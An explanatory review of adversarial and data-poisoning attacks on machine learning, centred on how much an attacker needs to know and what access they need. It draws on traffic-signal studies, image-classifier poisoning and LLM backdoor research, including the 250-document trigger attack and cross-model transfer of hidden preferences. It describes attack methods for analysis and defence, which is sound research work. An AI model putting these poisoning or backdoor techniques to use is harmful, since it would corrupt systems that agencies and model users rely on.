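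Apruzzese and colleagues' best evidence comes from phishing, where criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security firm gave the researchers access to the records of a commercial detector that examines images of web pages. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that somebody might have designed to confuse the detector. The tricks were crude, such as a blurred or cropped logo, or a company name in a different style. None looked like the product of a gradient calculation, although the researchers admit that they can't be certain.

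This finding is limited because the researchers looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A better attack would have made the detector classify its page as harmless with high confidence, so the researchers would not have examined that page.

The paper's other cases help explain why attackers might avoid the methods that researchers study. Facebook's spam defences have four layers, which check for automated activity, fake accounts, unusual behaviour and banned content. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer blocked them, and repeated tests may trigger the automation layer. Even full knowledge of the content model would therefore solve only part of the spammer's problem. Someone trying to poison a city's traffic forecast might also get little feedback, since the forecast passes through other software and staff before it affects a signal.

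But complicated systems aren't always safe from people who know little about them. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and could see only the score each detector gave. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven. The winners sent 320 queries, but needed two people and 42 days. One person came third with 608 queries in 12 days. A paper that measures an attacker's effort only in queries would rank the winners' attack higher, even though the third-place attack would suit an attacker who is short of time better.

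All of these cases are decision-time attacks, so they don't show how people poison training data. Later work has added little evidence about poisoning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, rating poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for most companies. They based these ratings partly on their own judgement. They also searched for documented cases and found no poisoning by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model. But they excluded attacks that people carried out without the help of algorithms, such as the one in 2016 in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot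 Tay to post racist messages. Tay learned from its conversations, so this was a training-time attack, and the users needed no knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this excluded sort of attack typical.

Defenders of worst-case research can reply that gradients are only a quick way to find a weakness, and that an attacker without them could find the same weakness by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument, assuming that a real attacker would search much as its own algorithm does, but would pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. This is plausible where an attacker can try many changes and see the results, but less plausible for an annual traffic model, which gives the attacker one attempt a year.

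### Little knowledge and good access

Tay's users knew very little about how the chatbot worked but had excellent access to it, because it learned from whatever they typed. Traffic signals may have similar weak points. Suppose a detector in a left-turn lane always reports a waiting car, and the signal responds with a 20-second maximum green followed by 4 seconds of yellow and red. If a full signal cycle takes 90 seconds, an empty lane can take up more than a quarter of it. An attacker who controlled the detector could cause this without knowing the controller's parameters or how it estimates queues. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies a related threat, in which a poorly informed attacker sends fake reports to a learned controller.

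Many studies assume an attacker who knows a lot about the system but has limited access to it. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against training-time attacks, assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture, its data sources and every detail of the defence. This attacker can tamper only with the training data, not with the training procedure or the finished model. Researchers call such an attacker strong, although an intruder with a stolen administrator's password might know much less and be able to do much more.

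The argument that a defence against an informed attacker also covers an uninformed one applies only if both can make the same changes. Write $H(K, \Delta)$ for the harm that an attacker can expect to do with knowledge $K$ and a set of possible changes $\Delta$. Then

$$H(\text{little}, \Delta) \leq H(\text{full}, \Delta)$$

but nothing guarantees that

$$H(\text{little}, \Delta_{\text{large}}) \leq H(\text{full}, \Delta_{\text{small}})$$

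The small example from the previous section breaks the second inequality. The harm there was $x + 2|x|$ for a number $x$ between −1 and 1, so the informed attacker did 3 units of harm, and the attacker who knew nothing and tossed a coin did 2 on average. If the coin-tosser has twice the access and can move $x$ between −2 and 2, the harm is either 6 or 2. That averages 4, which is more than the informed attacker's 3.

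Researchers who study the worst case can fix this by allowing larger changes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the data and of the model throughout training, and who can replace up to $n$ training records with anything. Such a guarantee would cover crude attacks as well as subtle ones. But $n$ would still have to be high enough, and someone who broke into a regional data archive might be able to replace every record in it.

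The complaint about access is an argument against combining full knowledge with small, tidy changes and calling the result the worst case, not really against assuming full knowledge. It also doesn't justify the unrealistic studies, because an attacker who doesn't know the model still has to get access somehow.

### What a road agency would protect first

If a road agency could pay for only one large security project next year, someone who thinks researchers exaggerate the attacker would probably spend the money on ordinary security. The Transportation Research Board's *Cybersecurity of Traffic Management Systems*, a project to write guidance for state and local agencies, concentrates on signal controllers and other field devices, the networks between them and their links to the control centre. For stored data, Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which are codes that no longer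 match if anyone changes a record, and suggest keeping older copies to go back to. But a signature wouldn't catch a reading that was already false when the agency signed it.

Raff and colleagues also offer a way to decide whether a model that resists decision-time attacks is worth having. Such models usually make more mistakes on normal data. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and $c$ the cost of a mistake caused by an attacker, relative to a normal mistake. They assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model and that the robust one makes no more mistakes on them than on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, their equation puts the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting at

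$$z = \frac{c\,p\,A}{1 - p + c\,p}$$

If the model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of its inputs are attacks and all mistakes do equal harm, the agency should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If mistakes caused by an attacker do ten times as much harm, it could give up 8.7 points. If attacks almost never happen, it should give up almost nothing. Nobody has reliable values for traffic signals of $p$, the share of inputs that are attacks, or $c$, the relative harm of mistakes an attacker causes, so people who think attackers are rare and people who fear serious damage could use the same formula and buy different things.

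An agency more worried about access would first find out which single break-in could affect the most junctions. The target might be the central signal server or a company that supplies probe data for the whole city. The agency could then restrict who can change settings on the server, and compare the supplier's data with data from its own loop detectors. A city with 400 junctions might secure most of its roadside cabinets later, since breaking into one affects only one junction.

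Under the worst-case view, the agency would plan to limit the damage after a break-in. It could cap how far any one data source can shift the green times, and have the signals return to a preset plan when sources disagree. Before buying a learned controller, it could also hire specialists to attack the controller with full knowledge of its design. Raff and colleagues partly agree with this view. They think robust models help most when attackers have stolen data in an earlier break-in or can take apart a copy of the product.

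### The facts in dispute

The choice between these projects depends on six factual questions:

- How much harm can an attacker do without knowing the control logic or the model, and can they learn enough by watching the lights?
- What share of the records, detectors or vehicles could one attacker alter, and how much damage would that share allow?
- Once inside, can an attacker set detector readings and signal timing freely, or do the controller's rules and hardware prevent the worst?
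- Would enough drivers believe false traffic information, and change their routes in the way the attack needs?
- Would the people and software that handle the data notice the changes before they did harm?
- Do attacks that succeed in simulation also work on real streets, where traffic changes and equipment fails for other reasons?

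## Does the attacker need to know the model?

An attacker who can exaggerate the queue on one approach to a junction may do as much damage with no knowledge of the signal controller as with a complete copy of it. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman found this in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*. They compared the delays caused by attackers with different amounts of knowledge, who all reported the same number of false vehicles to the same deep reinforcement learning (DRL) controller. The attacks targeted the controller's decisions after it had finished training.

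### False queues at a Cologne junction

The experiment simulated a real four-way intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, a learned controller picked one of eight combinations of green lights that don't conflict. It based each choice on 16 numbers: the queue length in each of eight incoming lanes, and how long the first vehicle in each queue had waited. All the numbers came from radio reports to the roadside, and the controller had no induction loops or cameras to check them against.

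The attacker saw only the four numbers for their own two-lane approach and the phase the controller chose. They couldn't see the other three approaches or the controller's parameters. They trained a surrogate on two simulated runs of normal traffic to predict the controller's next phase. This surrogate was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for one trained on all 16 numbers.

Before each decision, the attacker used the surrogate to search for a false queue that would change the controller's choice of phase, then reported that queue to the real controller. To keep the attack realizable, the attacker could only add vehicles, and only to the queues on their own approach.

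Saleh and colleagues compared this attacker with several others. The average waits below are for a limit of ten false vehicles per lane.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the controller | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | about 5 s |
| Adds a random number of vehicles | None | about 10 s |
| Plans with the surrogate | Learned from one approach and the chosen phases | 15 to 16 s |
| Always reports the maximum | None | about 17 s |
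| White-box, realizable | Complete | about 17 s |
| White-box, free to change any input up or down | Complete | about 56 s |

The attacker who always reported ten extra vehicles per lane did as much harm as the white-box attacker limited to realizable changes, without using a surrogate or watching the lights. Seeing the whole junction also helped little. An attacker whose surrogate was trained on all 16 numbers raised the average wait to 16.7 seconds, compared with 15.4 for an attacker whose surrogate was trained on a single approach to the junction. With 20 false vehicles per lane, the single-approach attacker caused a slightly longer wait, at 27.2 seconds compared with 26.7.

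The delay came from cross traffic waiting at red lights for vehicles that didn't exist. In the surrogate attack, the attacker's approach went from getting 46 percent of the green time to getting 66 percent. The average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. A driver could therefore use this attack to get through the junction faster.

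### Why knowledge added so little

The attacker already knew which way to push. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of false vehicles in the two lanes, each between 0 and 10, and let $H(a,b)$ be the resulting harm. If an extra false vehicle never reduces the harm, then

$$H(a,b) \leq H(10,10)$$

for every choice of $a$ and $b$. The best attack is to report ten vehicles in both lanes, whatever the controller's parameters are. Knowing the model would tell the attacker how steeply $H$ rises, but that wouldn't change what they should do.

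The same would be true of the earlier example, where the harm is $x + 2|x|$, if the attacker could only increase $x$. An attacker who knew nothing about the model would then also end up at $x = 1$ and do the full 3 units of harm.

Saleh and colleagues describe random inflation as a failure, although it nearly doubled the average wait. It may have done less harm mainly because it reported fewer false vehicles. With the limit raised to 20 per lane, random inflation produced an average wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always reporting ten. If the random numbers averaged half the limit, both attackers reported about ten false vehicles per lane.

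Saleh and colleagues also tried a more selective attack, which did much worse. It used a rule from earlier research to attack only at moments that looked critical on the surrogate. It intervened in about 4 percent of decisions, compared with 77 percent for the main surrogate attack, and had no measurable effect on the average wait. The surrogate still had some use, since it let the attacker choose between causing general disruption and getting more green time for themselves, and do so with fewer false reports than the attacker who always reported the maximum.

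The 56-second result is harder to interpret. That attacker could raise or lower any of the 16 inputs, including those from the other approaches. Even if they only pushed each input as far up or down as possible, there would be $2^{16}$, or 65,536, combinations to choose from, and the best one would change with the traffic. Knowledge of the controller would probably help a lot. But Saleh and colleagues didn't give an uninformed attacker the same freedom, so it's unclear how much of the additional 39 seconds came from knowledge and how much from access.

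The 17-second figure isn't a proven maximum for realizable attacks, because the white-box attacker searched for false queues that would change the controller's next decision rather than maximise delay over the whole run. An attacker who planned several decisions ahead might do more damage, but would need to know more about the controller.

### How far the Cologne result goes

The attacker knew little but had a lot of access. They controlled the whole report for one approach, either through a compromised device that compiles it or by running enough Sybil identities to look like a queue. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that a single authenticated car could pose as ten. The attack used ten false vehicles in each of two lanes, 20 in total, and the simulation didn't check whether such a queue was plausible or had formed impossibly fast.

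The result comes from a single intersection, and the controller used for most of the figures was unusually vulnerable. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack on five separately trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. (They still list as a limitation that all results come from one trained controller, which contradicts this test.) The attack still worked when traffic changed. With 20 percent less demand, the wait rose from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds, and with 20 percent more, from 8.3 to 17.4.

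Even under the most damaging realizable attack, with 20 false vehicles per lane, the learned controller produced an average wait of 28 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for a fixed-time signal on the same traffic. The fixed-time plan may have been badly suited to the junction, but a city that switched to it in response to this attack would still have made drivers wait longer.

Earlier studies mostly assumed attackers who had information about more of the traffic. Saleh and colleagues compare their attack with seven others on signal control. Only one of the seven requires the controller's parameters, but all of them require information from beyond a single approach to the intersection, and six involve more than one attacking vehicle or device. A "black-box" attacker, who doesn't have the model's parameters, can therefore still know far more about the traffic than anyone could see from the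 roadside.

### Learning the logic from radio messages

An attacker can also copy a controller that uses a conventional algorithm. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, studied the connected-vehicle signal system I-SIG. Chen and colleagues had analysed the same system, assuming that the attacker had its source code. Huang and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by listening.

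I-SIG plans a full signal cycle, carries out only the first half, and then plans again. That half covers the movements on either the main street or the side street. To make each plan, I-SIG takes a snapshot of the vehicles within radio range and estimates when each will arrive by dividing its distance from the stop line by its speed. It then calculates the green times that should minimise delay or queues. A car 150 metres away at 15 metres per second should arrive in 10 seconds. If it reports a speed of 5 metres per second instead, the estimate becomes 30 seconds, and I-SIG may hold the green for it.

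The roadside unit also broadcasts the colour of each light and the time left before it changes, so anyone with a connected car can collect the controller's decisions along with its inputs. Huang and colleagues simulated 30 hours of such messages, which contained 2,206 timing decisions.

They trained two decision trees on these records. A decision tree predicts a number by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than nine cars are queueing, and then averaging the past cases that gave the same answers. One tree predicted the length of the half-cycle, and the other predicted the first green within it. They subtracted the first green from the half-cycle to get the second.

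The attacker didn't know which features of the traffic I-SIG took into account, so Huang and colleagues started with six candidates and added them one at a time, keeping whichever improved the predictions most. They added the number of approaching vehicles first and the estimated arrival time second. Adding a third feature made the predictions worse. The earlier analysis of the source code had identified the same two features.

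The final surrogate was off by an average of 1.3 seconds for the half-cycle and 0.5 seconds for the first green. Huang and colleagues also had the surrogate control the simulated junction for five hours in place of I-SIG, and total delay rose by only 1.5 percent.

To plan an attack, they looked for the false data that would change the predicted timings most:

$$\max_{X_a} \; \| f(X_o) - f(X_a) \|_2$$

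$X_o$ is the traffic the attacker observes, $X_a$ is the same traffic with the false vehicles added, and $f$ is the surrogate's prediction of the four green times. If the false vehicles lengthened two of the predicted green times by 6 and 8 seconds and did not change the other two, the Euclidean distance between $f(X_o)$ and $f(X_a)$ would be $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$ seconds.

Adding one false vehicle with a late arrival time whenever I-SIG planned its green lights increased total delay by 19 percent. Adding up to ten false vehicles at a time, which raised the count of approaching traffic, increased it by 23 percent. One false vehicle at a time could therefore cause most of the damage, with much less false data than in Cologne.

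This experiment shows that an attacker can soon learn the control logic if the signal broadcasts its decisions, but not that the attacker needed to learn it. Huang and colleagues didn't test an attacker without a surrogate. Theirs could only add vehicles and make arrivals later, so which way to alter the data may again have been obvious. The surrogate did help to choose which of the four movements to target, but an attacker who always added one slow car to the same movement might have done nearly as well, or might have caused much less delay.

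The surrogate's task was also easy because demand stayed at 400 vehicles per hour on every movement. On a real street, the attacker would have to learn the logic from both quiet and busy periods.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a signal could add random noise to its timings to mislead anyone trying to copy it. But this would make the signal less efficient at all times, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who always reports the maximum, like the one in Cologne.

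### Early tests of poisoning without full knowledge

Knowledge could matter more in training-time attacks, where the attacker has to commit to the altered records in advance.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, objected that "black-box" hides several different kinds of ignorance. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

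- **Features:** which of the measurements used by the model the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about how the model learns.
- **Instances:** which training records the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which of the measurements the attacker can change.

A road agency would learn very little about an attacker from a single label such as "grey-box". For example, an attacker might know that a traffic forecast uses a standard type of regression and have most of last year's detector counts, but not know that the forecast also uses weather data. They might also be able to alter the detectors on only one road.

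Suciu and colleagues tested these differences with StingRay, an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen target. StingRay starts with genuine records that resemble the target but have the label the attacker wants. It copies a few of the target's features into them, drops any altered record that would noticeably harm the model's overall performance, and continues until a surrogate model misclassifies the target.

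The StingRay attack on an image classifier worked nearly as well when the attacker had only partial knowledge. It succeeded 70 percent of the time with full knowledge, and between 62 and 71 percent of the time when the attacker lacked some of the features, the exact architecture or the training data.

The results were very different for a detector of malicious Android apps. StingRay succeeded in 50 percent of cases with full knowledge, in about a third when the attacker used a different learning algorithm or different settings, and in only 3 percent when the attacker knew a fifth of the features. That last attack had appeared to work 79 percent of the time on the attacker's own surrogate model. An attacker who misses important features can therefore greatly overestimate their chances and cannot discover this before the victim trains the model.

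The study also included a decision-time attack on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The attack's success rate fell from 80 percent with full knowledge to between 3 and 20 percent when the attacker lacked features, training records or the right architecture. So training-time attacks don't always depend more on knowledge than decision-time ones. The attacker in this case had to choose which pixels to change in each image, whereas the attacker in Cologne only had to increase a number.

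*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares several well-known poisoning attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions. Feature collision, one of these attacks, shows why knowledge of the model might matter. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a frog, for example, so that the model's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen aeroplane picture. People still see a frog and label it as one. A model trained on the altered picture learns to classify images with similar representations as frogs, so it misclassifies the aeroplane. A different model may represent the two pictures in completely different ways, in which case the attack fails.

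In the main comparison, the victim took a model that someone else had trained and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker had that exact model, and 8.5 percent of the time against models with other architectures. On a second, harder set of images, the success rate fell from 100 to 10.5 percent.

Small changes in procedure reduced the attacks' success similarly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added routine practices such as randomly cropping and flipping the training images, the success rate of one backdoor attack fell from 86 percent to 1 percent. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92 to 7 percent when they only flipped the target picture horizontally. The 2021 version of *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* calls such attacks "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup".

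Attackers can prepare for a model they don't know by planning the attack on several architectures at once. With 250 poisoned images, a feature collision attack planned on a single model worked 93 percent of the time against that model but only 17 percent of the time against unfamiliar ones. When the attack was planned on several architectures, it worked 79 percent of the time against a known model and 69 percent against an unfamiliar one. This closed most of the gap while reducing success against the known model, but the attacker had to poison a tenth of the training data.

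### What newer attacks need to know

Recent backdoor attacks transfer much better between models. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varied the architecture and training method of the attacker's surrogate model but kept the victim model the same. The success rate never changed by more than 3.28 percent, and in 18 of 25 settings it changed by less than 1 percent. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), an attack that hides a second task in a small training set succeeded 98.8 percent of the time when the victim model had the surrogate's architecture and 97.9 percent when it had a different one.

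One attack doesn't use a surrogate at all. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, worked out a backdoor trigger with pen-and-paper mathematics, using only the fact that the victim classifies photographs. They wanted a faint pattern $\delta$ that would stand out as much as possible from the normal variation between images, which they measured as

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the brightness of each pixel varies and how closely it follows the others. For example, an image with only two neighbouring pixels might have a variance of 1 for each pixel and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Brightening both pixels by one unit gives a low score of $2/(1+0.9)$, or about 1.05, because neighbouring pixels often get brighter together. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount gives $2/(1-0.9)$, or 20. In a full image, the same reasoning leads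 to a checkerboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels.

Yang and colleagues added this pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training images in a standard dataset, without changing any labels or shifting any pixel by more than 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The trigger then worked up to 96 percent of the time and outperformed the comparable attacks they tested, most of which need a surrogate. As in Cologne, the attacker could work out the useful direction without seeing the model, but still needed access to images of the right class in the training set and had to add the pattern to the model's inputs later.

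Backdoors probably transfer well between models because the attacker adds the trigger to both the training data and the test input. The attack works on any model that learns to associate the trigger with a label, whatever else the model has learned. An attack on one particular unaltered input has to move the model's decision boundary in the right place, which differs from model to model.

Even backdoors can fail if the surrogate differs too much from the victim. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes an attack that uses a surrogate to pick which texts to poison. The attack transferred well between three transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It generally did worse against transformers when the surrogate had an older design, especially on film reviews.

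The victim's training data can matter as much as the model's architecture. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, studied models that process computer code. Fixed triggers, such as a line of code that never runs, work across datasets but are easy for defenders to spot. Triggers tailored to each piece of code are harder to spot, but earlier versions became much less effective when the victim trained on data unlike the attacker's.

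Chang and colleagues partly solved this by training the surrogate to perform well even after small changes to its parameters. A weakness that survives such changes is more likely to exist in other models too. Their attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on average when the victim's dataset differed from the attacker's. But the attack needed a surrogate and a good supply of public code, which an attacker targeting a private traffic archive might not have.

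Poisoning transfers less predictably between language models. An earlier method passed a hidden preference from one model to another through apparently unrelated training text, but it mostly failed when the two models came from different families. Draganov and colleagues developed a version that worked across families. They used Google's Gemma 3 to write text with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, then trained other models on it. When asked for their favourites, Qwen3 named Reagan in 96 percent of answers, Llama 3.1 in 74 percent and Gemma 4 in 6 percent, while models trained on clean text never did. When the target was Catholicism, the rate was 12 percent for Qwen3 and 38 percent for Gemma 4. An attacker who didn't know which model the victim would train could therefore expect some effect but couldn't predict its size. In these tests, every training example came from the poisoned source.

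Attacks on a single chosen target remain the best evidence that knowing the model matters, but recent tests are scarce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such attacks suffer a "severe performance drop" when the attacker has only a surrogate model. However, they cite the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues for this and tested only white-box attackers themselves. Zhao and colleagues still listed transfer between models as an open problem for poisoning in 2025.

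Xu and colleagues found that full knowledge of the model doesn't guarantee success. They ran 900 white-box attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, with eight trials each, and the average success rate was 79 percent. About 59 percent of the attacks worked every time, but 17 percent worked in fewer than 40 percent of trials. Pictures that a clean model often misclassified during training were generally easier to attack. An attacker who has a decent surrogate model and doesn't mind which picture they target might therefore do well by picking an easy one.

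This fits with *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), which identified the victim's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the main influences on whether an attack carries over from the surrogate to the victim. This held for both training-time and decision-time attacks. An attacker may therefore do better with a rough copy of a vulnerable model than with a close copy of a robust one.

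### When knowledge helps

Knowing the model helps an attacker most when they want one specific result, can change only a little data, and can't tell in advance which changes will work. It helps much less when they can only add vehicles and any delay is enough, or when they can plant a trigger and use it later.

How much secrecy helps a road agency varies in the same way. Hiding the control logic wouldn't have protected the Cologne junction, because the most damaging realizable attack didn't use it. Hiding which data a forecasting model uses could help more, since StingRay did badly against the malware detector when the attacker knew few of its features.

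How much an attacker needs to know about a traffic forecasting model would depend largely on how much of its training data they can change. Suppose they want the model to underestimate evening traffic on a road that normally carries 1,000 vehicles an hour. If they can change every stored evening count to 800, almost any model will learn to predict about 800, and the attacker doesn't need to know how it works. If they can change only one evening in fifty, a simple average falls from 1,000 to 996. To do more than that, they would have to find out which records influence the model most.

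## How much of the data can an attacker change?

Studies of regression often assume that an attacker can control up to 20 percent of the training set. If the attacker in the last example lowered one in five stored evening counts from 1,000 to 800, a simple average would fall from 1,000 to 960. But a road agency can't tell from the percentage whether anyone could reach that many records.

### Where the 20 percent ceiling came from

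In their 2018 study of regression, Jagielski and colleagues observed that earlier work had rarely poisoned more than 20 percent of the data. They gave two reasons, neither based on measurements of how much data attackers can reach. The first is that in crowdsourcing or the analysis of computer network traffic, an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants or packets. The second is that if much more of the data were false, it might be impossible to learn an accurate regression.

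In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adopted the same 20 percent ceiling for the same reasons. They added that a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is false can assume 20 percent as the worst case. This turned an observation about what earlier papers had tested into an estimate of the most an attacker could do.

The figure also depends on how the attacker works. If they add $p$ false records to $n$ genuine ones, the poisoning rate is

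$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

If an attacker adds 20 false records to 100 genuine ones, 16.7 percent of the data is false. The attacker would have to add 25 to reach 20 percent, but could reach the same share by altering 20 of the existing records.

The percentage of readings changed is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Suppose a city has 400 detectors that each store a reading every five minutes, or 42 million readings a year in total. An attacker limited to 0.1 percent could change 42,000 of them. A single detector produces that many in 146 days, so access to one roadside cabinet would be enough. If the 42,000 readings had to be spread evenly across the city, the attacker would need access to all 400 cabinets or to the archive. Someone with access to the archive could change all 42 million readings, and would stop at 0.1 percent only to avoid notice.

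The smaller the share of false data, the more the genuine data dilutes it. The number of false records also matters because the attacker has to produce each one, and how hard that is depends largely on how the attacker gains access.

### Buying expired web addresses

Attackers can sometimes gain access very cheaply when the data comes from the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses, with a caption or name for each picture. Users have to download the pictures, often years after somebody compiled the list. By then some of the addresses have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different pictures.

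In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, at least 40,000 images in either dataset, for $60 a year. The attacker couldn't have changed the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone was enough. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

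Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the training data even if a volunteer removes it an hour later. They estimated from 18 months of past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep the real share lower.

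Both attacks alter training data and require no inside access. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought web addresses to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, which are codes that stop matching if an image changes. Checking images against these hashes works against this kind of poisoning but discards a lot of data. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

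### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, questioned whether a percentage is the right measure. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data.

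With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. These percentages make the largest model seem about 20 times easier to poison, although the attacker added the same number of documents to both training sets.

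Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

However, these behaviours are narrow, and the attacker could write each poisoned document freely. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

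Getting 250 documents into a training set may take far more than 250 attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages. When they inserted false comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9 percent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those got through developers' filters. The overall chance for a page picked at random is

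$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage this. But they counted every page with comments as open to the attacker, so moderators and spam filters could increase the number of pages needed. Text in online adverts, by contrast, had essentially no chance of getting in, because the software that collects web pages doesn't capture it.

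Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Models of all sizes became biased, but later training on clean conversations removed much of the bias. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent.

The attack in this study had no trigger, and the researchers fixed the share of poisoned text rather than the amount, so the study wasn't a replication of the 250-document result. At the same share, their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, but the two were about equally biased before the later training. If only the amount mattered, the largest model should have been more biased, unless the smallest was already as biased as it could become.

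### When the share matters again

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general instead of planting a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's performance on clean text then depends on the share of poisoned training data, $\varepsilon$, roughly as

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss of quality, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained.

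For a simple, smooth model, $a$ is normally 2. For example, false counts on 2 percent of evenings shift the average evening count by 4 vehicles, which adds $4^2 = 16$ to the mean squared error. False counts on 20 percent of evenings shift it by 40, which adds 1,600. The added error grows a hundredfold when the share of false counts grows tenfold, because the error starts at its minimum, where the curve is flat.

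This rule didn't hold for the language models, whose fitted exponent wasn't a whole number. Halder and colleagues show how this could happen when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In their simplified model, the chance of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a larger $q$ means fewer extremes. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of things to learn grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ if data is plentiful. For $q = 3$, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then divide the damage by about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second, compared with 100 in the smooth case.

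In all three cases, a fixed number of false records does less harm as the dataset grows. This is consistent with the 250-document result. A rare trigger phrase hardly appears in clean text, so training on that text doesn't change how the model responds to the phrase, whereas the model's general quality depends on all of its training data.

### When every record needs a phone

Getting enough access can also be difficult. In federated learning, phones or other devices each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server, which averages them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) challenged researchers' earlier conclusion that poisoning was a serious threat to such systems. It found that earlier attacks and defences typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50 percent of the devices. Google's phone keyboard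 learns in this way and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25 percent.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1 percent a realistic limit for an attacker who only puts false data on devices, and 0.01 percent for one who breaks into devices and sends false updates directly. Without any defence, these attacks affected accuracy as follows.

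| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

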